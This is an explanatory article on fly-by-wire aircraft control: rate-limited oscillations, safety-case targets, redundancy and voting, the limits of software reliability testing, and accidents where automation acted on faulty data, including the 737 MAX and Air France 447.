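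The surfaces were already at their limits, so the computer's stabilising corrections had little effect. The delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response grew from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. The Gripen diverges about half as fast as the X-29, and at that rate an error would grow about elevenfold in 0.8 seconds. The nose pitched up steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

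This accident began as an oscillation in roll but ended as a divergence in pitch. Letting go of the stick usually stops a pilot-induced oscillation on a stable aircraft, but on an unstable one it works only if the control surfaces can catch up before the error becomes too large to correct.

The YF-22 was a prototype of the F-22 fighter. On 25 April 1992, its pilot flew low over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for photographs, then came round again. On the second pass, the pilot selected full power and raised the landing gear, and at about 40 feet the nose began to swing up and down. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot escaped. The National Research Council reports that the aircraft was destroyed, but Stein wrote that it was nearly lost.

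Raising the YF-22's landing gear had changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The aircraft could also swivel its engine nozzles to help turn the nose, a mode its engineers had designed for steep angles at high altitude. The test rules required the pilot to switch this mode off near the ground, but the test team had left it on. Small stick movements now required the tail surfaces to move at nearly full speed.

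During the oscillation, the tail surfaces swung about 20 degrees each way, moving at their limit of 60 degrees per second. A smooth swing of that size at that frequency would have needed a peak speed of 84 degrees per second. The nozzles were also at their limit, and lagged about 0.1 seconds behind the tail. The pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, said, "I thought something had broken". Investigators found no malfunction, and pilots could not reproduce the oscillation in a ground simulator.

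Airliners have had similar oscillations. In April 1995, an A320 approaching Washington in gusty wind rolled from side to side for 30 seconds while the captain made 12 large movements of the sidestick. The A320 is not statically unstable, so these oscillations can happen without an unstable airframe, although instability leaves less time to recover from them.

### Design remedies

The preferred remedy in the National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997) is to prevent the control program from ever commanding the actuators to move faster than they can. This is easiest if the designers choose fast enough actuators early in the project.

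Designers can also remove unnecessary delay from the program. Many control programs add up the error over time, so that a small but persistent error produces a growing correction. If the control surface has already reached its limit, the sum can keep growing even though the surface can move no further. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface will not move back until the program has removed this excess. Engineers call this problem integrator windup, and capping the sum prevents it.

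Making the controls less sensitive helps too. After a C-17 transport rocked from side to side on a test landing in 1993, its engineers reduced the response to the stick and removed some filters that added lag. Airbus made the A320 less sensitive to sideways stick movements. Some airlines had not installed that change before the Washington incident because regulators did not yet require it.

These changes cannot remove the underlying trade-off. Stein pointed out that a control program designed for slower actuators will hold an unstable aircraft less steadily, so there was a limit to how much redesign could improve the Gripen. The first redesign did not prevent the crash in Stockholm, but the second succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. If an aircraft needs both large margins and precise control, the designers may have to change the aircraft itself, by fitting faster actuators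 or setting tighter limits on its centre of gravity.

Another approach is to tell the pilot what is happening. Klyde developed a system that compares the control surface's actual position with the position the pilot commanded. When the gap becomes too large, the system pushes back on the stick and makes the aircraft less sensitive to it. Test pilots tried the system in a Learjet with adjustable handling and lost control much less often when it did both.

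Testing has to include abrupt and unreasonable commands, because gentle ones may never reach the rate limit. Saab developed a simulator test in which the stick goes fully back and fully forward repeatedly, reversing each time the nose reaches its highest or lowest point, with roll commands added. Each full movement is called a "klonk", and the aircraft must still be stable and controllable after a set number of them. The National Research Council also advised manufacturers to use many different pilots. None of the first five pilots to test the Boeing 777 had trouble on landing, but on the 35th landing its nose pitched up and down three times after touchdown.

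## How can a control system that must not fail be shown to be safe enough?

Engineers combine several kinds of evidence to show that a control system is safe enough, because testing alone cannot. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of about one in a billion in each hour of flight, and confirming that by running the computers would take hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers therefore also calculate how often redundant hardware will fail, search for faults that could disable every channel at once, and follow strict procedures when they write the software. Many add a back-up of a different design. Software is the hardest part to prove safe, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

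### When the computer's failure is the aircraft's failure

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an autopilot on a stable aircraft, the argument can rely on the crew as a backup. If the autopilot fails, a warning sounds and a pilot takes over, so the autopilot need only be moderately reliable.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on airliner systems, limits how far a manufacturer can rely on the crew in this way. The warning has to come while the pilots can still prevent a catastrophe. The manufacturer has to check that they will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time, without exceptional skill or strength. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of a crew error. If the crew's task passes these checks, the manufacturer can assume that they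 will do it correctly. Otherwise, it has to change the task or the system.

If the control system of an aircraft like the X-29 failed, the pilot could not react in time to save it. Half a second would be a quick response to an unexpected warning, but an error that doubles every 0.12 seconds grows about eighteenfold in that time. The safety case therefore has to rest on the control system alone. If the system fails completely once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft crashes at the same rate.

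### The civil target of one in a billion

The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability should be around one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure for a "hazardous" failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people, is one in ten million.

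The one-in-a-billion limit comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic ones and allowed each to happen no more than once in a billion hours.

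Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours in total, so a failure exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever happening. If the type really had 100 possible kinds of failure, all at the limit, we would expect about nine accidents. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals and that service experience with the whole method has been acceptable.

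A low calculated probability of failure is not enough by itself. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible failures. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Military designers can accept more risk because an ejection seat may save the pilot when the aircraft is lost. The crashes of the two Gripens and the YF-22 killed nobody, and both programmes continued. A similar airliner crash could kill hundreds of people. An ejection seat does not protect people on the ground, however, and Grumman's study of the X-29 suggests that at high speed the pilot might have had less than half a second to eject.

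### What redundancy achieves

Suppose one channel, meaning a computer with its own sensors and power supply, fails once in 10,000 hours. Its chance of failing in a one-hour flight, q, is then 0.0001. Designers can fit three channels and follow the majority, so that the system fails only if at least two channels fail in the same flight. If the failures are independent, the chance is

3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 3q² = 0.00000003

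or 3 in 100 million. This is more than 3,000 times better than one channel but still 30 times worse than the civil target.

With four channels, the system can vote out the first failed channel and then the second, leaving two that agree. It fails when it loses a third channel. The chance of that is about 4q³, or 4 in a trillion, which is 250 times lower than the target.

These figures assume that every channel works at take-off. If one of three channels has already failed and nobody has noticed, losing either of the others removes the majority, and the chance of system failure in the next hour rises to 2 in 10,000. The FAA therefore wants monitors that reveal hidden failures. Longer flights also raise the risk per hour, because a channel that fails early leaves the rest of the flight with less protection. On a ten-hour flight, the three-channel system's average risk per hour is ten times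 as high as on a one-hour flight.

The assumption of independence matters far more. If 1 per cent of channel failures come from a cause that disables all the channels together, the chance of such a failure is 0.01 times 0.0001, or 1 in a million per hour, and adding channels does not reduce it.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure per hour, independent failures only | Chance per hour if 1% of failures hit every channel |
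|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Majority of three | 3 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| Four channels, failing when three are lost | 4 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

Shared failures make up 97 per cent of the three-channel system's risk and nearly all of the four-channel system's. These channels could meet the target only if no more than one failure in 100,000 were shared.

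The FAA's guidance lists many possible shared causes of failure, including a fire, leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. Manufacturers have to examine each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also study outside events such as lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre. Separating wires and power supplies protects against many of these causes, but not against a mistake in the program that all the computers run.

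### How channels vote

Majority voting is simple when channels produce identical commands. But in flight their sensors give slightly different readings, so healthy channels may command slightly different movements of a control surface. Many systems therefore use the middle value. If three channels command 2.0, 2.1 and 20 degrees, the surface moves 2.1 degrees, whereas the average would move it about 8 degrees.

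Taking the middle value also saves time, because it stops one bad command from reaching the control surface even before the fault is detected. A system that switches to a spare has to detect the fault first, and on an aircraft with an unstable pole of 6 radians per second, an error grows by about 80 per cent in a tenth of a second.

The system permanently excludes a channel when that channel differs from the others by more than a set threshold. Ordinary noise will remove healthy channels if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high can leave a faulty channel in the vote, and a second failure may then make the whole system fail.

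*Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes how this went wrong on the AFTI/F-16, an experimental F-16 fighter. To save money, its designers wanted three channels to survive two failures, which had previously required four channels. They also left the three computers unsynchronised, because they feared that lightning or interference could disable all three through a shared timing signal. As a result, the computers read the sensors at slightly different moments.

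On the aircraft's 44th flight, the pilot pressed the rudder pedal fully at 170 knots, the speed below which the program was meant to phase out pedal commands. Sensor noise and the timing differences gave the computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots, so each let through a different amount of the command. Their outputs drifted apart until each computer registered the other two as failed. An analogue back-up should then have taken over, but the program did not select it because the designers had assumed that two failures would not happen at once. The pilot landed safely on a single channel.

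No hardware had failed, and the computers had followed their specification. The test team had seen false warnings on earlier flights and had accepted the risk that several channels might drop out together. Mackall concluded that design oversights like this were more serious than the hardware failures and coding errors found in the programme. The random timing also made full testing impossible, since nobody could try every timing difference.

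The X-29's designers synchronised the computers in its three digital channels. Chacon and McBride (1988) explain in *Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* that the computers started each cycle together, exchanged sensor readings, calculated the commands and checked that the results were identical. Separate circuits then chose the middle value and sent it to the actuators.

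### Back-ups of a different design

Engineers can protect against a shared design fault by using a second system with different hardware, different software or no software at all. They have done this in several ways on the X-29, the Space Shuttle, the A320 and the Boeing 777.

| Vehicle | Main system | Back-up | What the pilot can do with the back-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 | Three identical digital channels | Three analogue channels, with their own rate gyroscopes | Recover from anywhere in the permitted range of flight and land, with automatic stabilisation |
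| Space Shuttle | Four identical computers running one program | A fifth computer running a separately written program | Switch to it by pressing a button, then complete the ascent or return and land |
| Airbus A320 | Two computers of one type and three of another for pitch and roll | Simpler control modes, then mechanical links to the rudder and tailplane trim | Fly and land in direct mode; with the mechanical links alone, hold the aircraft steady while restoring the computers |
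| Boeing 777 | Three primary computers, each containing three different processors | Secondary and direct modes, then cables to the tailplane and two spoilers | Fly and land in direct mode; with the cables alone, hold roughly straight and level flight while restoring the system |

The X-29 and the Shuttle had no mechanical controls to fall back on. According to NASA, if one of the X-29's digital computers failed, the other two kept working, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue system. That system also stabilised the aircraft, so the pilot was never in unaided control. Even the mode used on the ground, which Chacon and McBride say was misleadingly called "direct electrical link", could stabilise the aircraft if something failed around take-off or landing.

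If one of the Shuttle's four main computers broke, the other three could outvote it, but all four ran the same program, so a fault in that program could have stopped them all. To protect against this, a fifth computer ran a program written by a different company. No crew ever had to use it in flight, so this protection was never tested on a mission.

The A320 has different kinds of computer working together from the start. PlaneFYI's *Flight Control Computer* describes two computers that mainly control pitch and roll, and three with different hardware and software that move the spoilers and can also take over pitch. In each computer, one part calculates commands and another checks them. If the two parts disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. The airframe is stable, so it can tolerate the short delay while another computer takes over.

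On the 777, the three processors in each primary computer come from different makers but run essentially the same program, which different compilers translate into machine code. These differences protect against faults in a processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in the original program. B777 Wiki's *Primary Flight Computers (PFC)* lists the aircraft's three modes as normal, secondary and direct. Direct mode bypasses the primary computers and removes the functions that keep the aircraft within safe limits.

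The mechanical links on the two airliners are too slow and weak for precise flying, and can only keep a stable aircraft under control for a few minutes. The back-up on an unstable aircraft must also stabilise it, so it has to meet almost the same standard as the system it replaces.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

If different teams write programs for the same task, they may make different mistakes, so a vote among the programs could remove most of the errors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Their example has three programs that each run once a second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more programs are wrong together at some point in an hour is about 1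 in 100 million. If independence cannot be assumed, the individual failure rates show only that the chance is between zero and about 1 in 100.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They obtained 27 versions and ran each on a million test cases. Each version failed on average about 7 times in 10,000 cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

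One likely explanation is that some cases are harder than others. If a requirement is ambiguous or a calculation has an awkward exception, separate teams may make mistakes at the same point. Using different programming languages and processors does not help, and neither does adding a second team if both work from the same faulty specification.

Critics have disputed how much the experiments prove. One important limit is that researchers can measure shared failures only in programs that fail fairly often, while flight-control programs should almost never fail. So nobody can confirm or rule out that very good programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would rate the system several hundred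 times safer than it was.

The experiments show that engineers cannot multiply two programs' small failure rates together and treat the result as the failure rate of the pair. A back-up program still helps whenever the main program fails and the back-up does not. The back-up on the AFTI/F-16 would have helped in this way if it had engaged.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, we need a test long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. This requires λT to be about 3, so the test has to run for 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would take about 340 years.

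Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion for a requirement ten times as strict, a failure chance of one in a billion over a whole ten-hour flight. They calculate that 10 copies would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure. If engineers changed the program because of that failure, they would, strictly speaking, have to start the test again.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this by tracking how a program improves as its bugs are removed, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The method also assumes that the trend would continue far beyond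 what the experimenters measured.

Airline service provides far more hours than any laboratory, but still too few. Airbus' *Accident Rates* counts 293 million flights by the latest generation of airliners up to the end of 2025. If the average flight lasted two hours, they flew about 600 million hours, a fifth of what the test requires. Those hours were also spread across many types of aircraft with different programs, and the makers changed the programs over time.

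The difficulty of testing depends on how often the program has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could test a system that receives one input a day in about 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot shorten its testing in the same way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Neither view gives much support to a claim that flight-control software has a measured failure probability of one in a billion.

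### What development standards offer instead

The FAA accepts that a complex system has too many possible states for engineers to test them all. The agency instead recommends "development assurance", a set of procedures meant to prevent mistakes or find them before the aircraft enters service. The procedures are stricter where a failure would have more serious effects. Separate industry standards cover whole aircraft systems, electronic hardware and software.

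The standard for software, DO-178, requires developers to write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirement. At the strictest level, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, people other than the original developers must check much of the work. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program raises the spoilers when the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are closed, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the spoilers rise.

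These procedures give reasons to think that few mistakes remain, but they do not produce a failure rate and cannot catch everything. On the AFTI/F-16, engineers changed the program so that all three computers would vote on an internal switch. The change passed extensive tests, but in flight the computers were still using the old, unvoted value. The written requirements can also be wrong, as on flight 44, even if the program satisfies all of them.

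Schedules can also put pressure on the process. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing abandoned a conservative development strategy for the 777's controls as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline. The final version of the main flight-control software arrived 11 months late, after scores of changes.

Mathematical checking can examine every state of a design model, which tests cannot do. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe its use on a display system for large airliners. Engineers wrote 593 properties that the design had to satisfy, and the checks helped them find and correct 98 errors in early versions. The method proves only that the model has the properties someone thought to write down. Cofer and colleagues also applied it to parts of an experimental flight-control system, but a control program that interacts with a moving aircraft is harder to check than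 a display.

Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a general standard may demand too much work on some parts of a system and too little on others, and that nobody may notice the gap because the standard does not spell out the safety argument. An explicit safety case can fit the particular system more closely, but Rushby also notes concern about how far regulators can trust certification based on such cases. A manufacturer could write a persuasive argument that omits an important hazard, whereas a standard at least requires every manufacturer to do certain checks.

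The most convincing safety case for an unstable aircraft would combine these methods. Calculations can estimate the risk of random hardware failures. Development standards and mathematical checks can reduce mistakes in the software, and a simpler back-up can protect against some of those that remain. The claim that the chance of failure is one in a billion would still rest partly on engineering judgement.

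### Accident rates across generations of airliners

Butler and Finelli predicted that without a major change in methods, disasters involving life-critical computers would almost certainly become more frequent. But Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* shows that the rate of fatal airliner accidents has fallen steadily since 1959, even as airlines made many more flights and computers took over more of the controls.

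Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe angles and speeds. Airbus reports that the fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower than the third's, and that the fourth had no such accidents in the ten years to 2025.

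The difference is large and appears in the kind of accident that envelope protection should prevent, which suggests that the technology helped. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of fly-by-wire, because the generations also differ in several other ways.

Fly-by-wire and envelope protection arrived together, so the figures cannot separate their effects. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* also credits part of the improvement to energy management systems, which help crews control speed and height. Airbus built the aircraft that made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so the comparison is partly between manufacturers. The comparison also comes from a company that sells these aircraft. Training, maintenance and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

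Airlines' safety records differ too. InTravelReport (2026), citing the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports that IATA members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 3.09. If safer airlines tend to fly newer aircraft, the newer aircraft will have a better record even if their design makes no difference. A fairer comparison would look at old and new aircraft flown by the same airlines on similar routes in the same years.

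Another problem is that accidents from loss of control in flight are so rare that one or two can greatly change the rate for a whole group of aircraft. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that there were none in 2025 in any generation of aircraft.

Fourth-generation airliners are also stable, so their record shows little about how safely computers can control an unstable airframe. The X-29 never lost control in 436 flights, but that is too few to establish a low failure rate. A system that failed on average once in 150 flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 436 without a failure.

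## What happens when automation acts on wrong data or hands control back?

Automation that receives wrong data can put a sound aircraft into a dive or a stall. The crew's chances of saving it depend on whether they can fly it without the automation and how soon they work out what has gone wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX was stable, and one crew flew it for nearly an hour and a half with the faulty function switched off. The pilots of Air France flight 447 also had a flyable aircraft, but they stalled it about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The crew of a B-2 at Guam had no manual backup controls, and the aircraft crashed 17 seconds after leaving the ground.

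### The B-2 at Guam

The B-2's computers work out its speed, height and angle of attack from 24 pressure sensors in its skin. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it is too large the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. On 23 February 2008, three of the sensors on one B-2 contained moisture.

*The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA briefing on the Air Force's findings, traces the accident to a routine calibration. About an hour before take-off, the crew saw a message that the air-data system needed calibrating. Technicians followed the published procedure, which corrects the sensors' zero readings, and the message disappeared. But three sensors were still wet, so the correction included the effect of the water. Just before take-off, the crew turned on the sensors' heaters, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, which made the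 correction wrong.

The crew had few clues that the data was wrong. Their altimeter was off by 136 feet, but no sign beside the runway gave the true height. During the take-off run a caution light came on for several seconds. The display already showed more than 100 knots, the speed at which B-2 crews decide whether to continue, and the light went out, so they carried on. The aircraft was moving 12 knots slower than the display showed. As it left the ground, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the air were striking the wing from above, and pitched the nose up to 30 degrees. The aircraft was too slow to climb so steeply and stalled. Both pilots ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground.

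Floyd Carpenter, the general who presented the findings, blamed the procedure. In Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*, he said the pilots had made no mistakes and the aircraft had performed as designed. Some maintainers had learned in 2006 to dry the sensors with the heaters before calibrating them, but they passed this on only by word of mouth. According to O'Connor and Lloyd, maintainers thought a calibration affected little more than the altimeter. NASA's *USAF B-2 Mishap* adds that only engineers who had designed the aircraft years earlier fully understood how its systems interacted.

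The aircraft was lost even though its other 21 sensors were sound. A single procedure had introduced errors into three sensors and cleared the message that might have revealed them. The Air Force now requires maintainers to turn on the heaters before every calibration.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably putting the label of one measurement on the value of another, so a value for something else could be sent as an angle of attack.

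The flight-control computers guarded against this by comparing all three angle-of-attack readings. They normally used the average of the first two, but if one of those differed greatly from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid data.

The crew saw confusing signs for two minutes before the flight path changed. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain tried the second one. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes false warnings of both a stall and an overspeed, which would require opposite responses. Then two data spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, and the computers pushed the nose down to escape a stall that did not exist.

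The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. The crew landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

Quicker reactions would have helped little, because the command was over almost before a person could respond. The design flaw had also gone undetected in every review and test in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB counted this as the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours and classed its effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Although the aircraft therefore met the limit of one hazardous failure in ten million hours, Airbus redesigned the program.

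Nobody found out what triggered the unit's fault. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, but it did not have enough evidence to decide.

### The A320 upset and recall of 2025

Radiation came under suspicion again 17 years later. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height, but the drop hurt several passengers, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

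On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. It suspected that one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons was vulnerable when running a recent version of its software. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to correct the fault before flying passengers again. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Most needed only the previous version of the software reloaded, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

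The solar explanation was provisional. EASA's order named the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day and that a cosmic ray from farther away was more likely. Either kind of radiation could flip a bit in a computer's memory. Most of the aircraft returned to service quickly once the old program was reloaded, which suggests that it tolerated such errors better.

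### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which made it too easy for the pilot to keep raising the nose. The rules require the pull on the control column to increase steadily as the aircraft approaches a stall. Many people wrongly believe that the MAX was an unstable aircraft that only software could fly.

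Boeing's solution was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash, describes it as a function for manual flight with the flaps up at high angles of attack. MCAS did nothing when the autopilot was flying or when the flaps were down for take-off and landing, so the aircraft could not have needed it to stay in the air. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in 2020, it reported that the aircraft was stable with or without MCAS.

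On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees wrong, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, the last before the first 737 MAX crash, the captain's control column began to shake just after take-off to warn of a stall. It kept shaking for the whole flight, which lasted about 96 minutes. During the flight, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold.

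After three of these movements, the captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tailplane. When he switched it back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew adjusted the tailplane by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. The flight shows that pilots could fly the MAX normally without MCAS, though it did not test the aircraft near a stall, where MCAS was supposed to help.

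The captain told the engineers in his report about disagreements in speed and altitude, but not about the shaking column or the switches. The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with 189 people aboard. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the tailplane nose-down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again and regained control, but MCAS resumed after they retracted them a second time. It activated 17 times in the next four and a quarter minutes, and each time the pilots reversed it with the electric trim switch.

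The captain was managing to hold the height while the first officer looked for the right checklist and the air traffic controller kept giving them new headings. Then the captain handed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been correcting the tailplane. The first officer corrected it too little. The pull on the column rose to 103 pounds, but this was not enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea about eleven minutes after take-off.

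KNKT criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's teamwork as well as the design. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The aircraft should have displayed a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional indicator. KNKT thought the message would have led engineers to the bad sensor.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the design also depended on a single sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the design assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and that Boeing had not simulated MCAS activating repeatedly by mistake. Boeing therefore rated the failure as "major", a class below hazardous.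 The Lion Air pilots took longer to respond, and were also coping with several false warnings.

The second crash, on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The left angle-of-attack sensor again gave false readings soon after take-off. This crew did switch off the tailplane motor, but they had left the engines at high thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tailplane kept them from turning it by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. So switching off the automation does not always undo what it has done, even on a stable aircraft.

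Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagree. It now activates only once for each real approach to a stall, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Air France 447

In the cases so far, a computer acted on false data. On Air France 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009, the automation detected that its data were unreliable and handed control to the pilots. According to the BEA, the French investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10 a.m., the displayed speed fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

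The flight controls also changed from normal to "alternate" mode, which does not prevent a stall. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot at the controls corrected this with large movements of the sidestick and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed rapidly. It would have stayed safe if he had kept the nose and the engine thrust near their usual cruise settings.

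The captain's speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. But the other co-pilot was reading out a confusing series of messages, none of them a warning that the airspeed was unreliable. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Then the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up.

The BEA suggested several reasons for the pilot's actions. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he extended the air brakes or tried to, and he may have believed that an Airbus could not stall. The flight director, a display that suggests how to steer, was also indicating that the nose should go up. Later the stall warning misled the crew, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low to be valid and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing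 to do. The captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, by which time the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

The problem extended beyond this crew. The BEA studied other flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This crew's two co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the stall announced in advance.

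### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. These are usually the hardest parts, such as taking over when something unexpected goes wrong.

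Automation takes away the practice that would prepare people to take back control. Manual skill fades without use, and people who rarely operate a system have less recent experience of how it behaves. Watching for faults is a poor substitute for practice, because people cannot pay close attention for long to something that hardly ever changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators almost never have to intervene.

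The Air France crew fit this description. The more experienced co-pilot had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but had made only nine landings. On long flights, the autopilot does nearly all the flying between takeoff and landing.

### Experiments on skill and takeover

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested how practice affects manual flying. They had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual steering guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed farther from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The groups also differed in other ways, such as the aircraft they normally flew, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

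*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues, 2014) reports a different weakness. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to read the instruments and move the controls was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

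These results are compatible. Lack of practice seems to make hand flying less precise, but most pilots can still do it well enough. Losing the ability to diagnose a problem is more dangerous. On Air France 447, the pilots handled the controls roughly at first, but the aircraft crashed because they never recognised the stall.

Surprise also makes emergencies harder for pilots to handle. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a sudden wind shift near the ground and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when these events came in the familiar form used in training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly.

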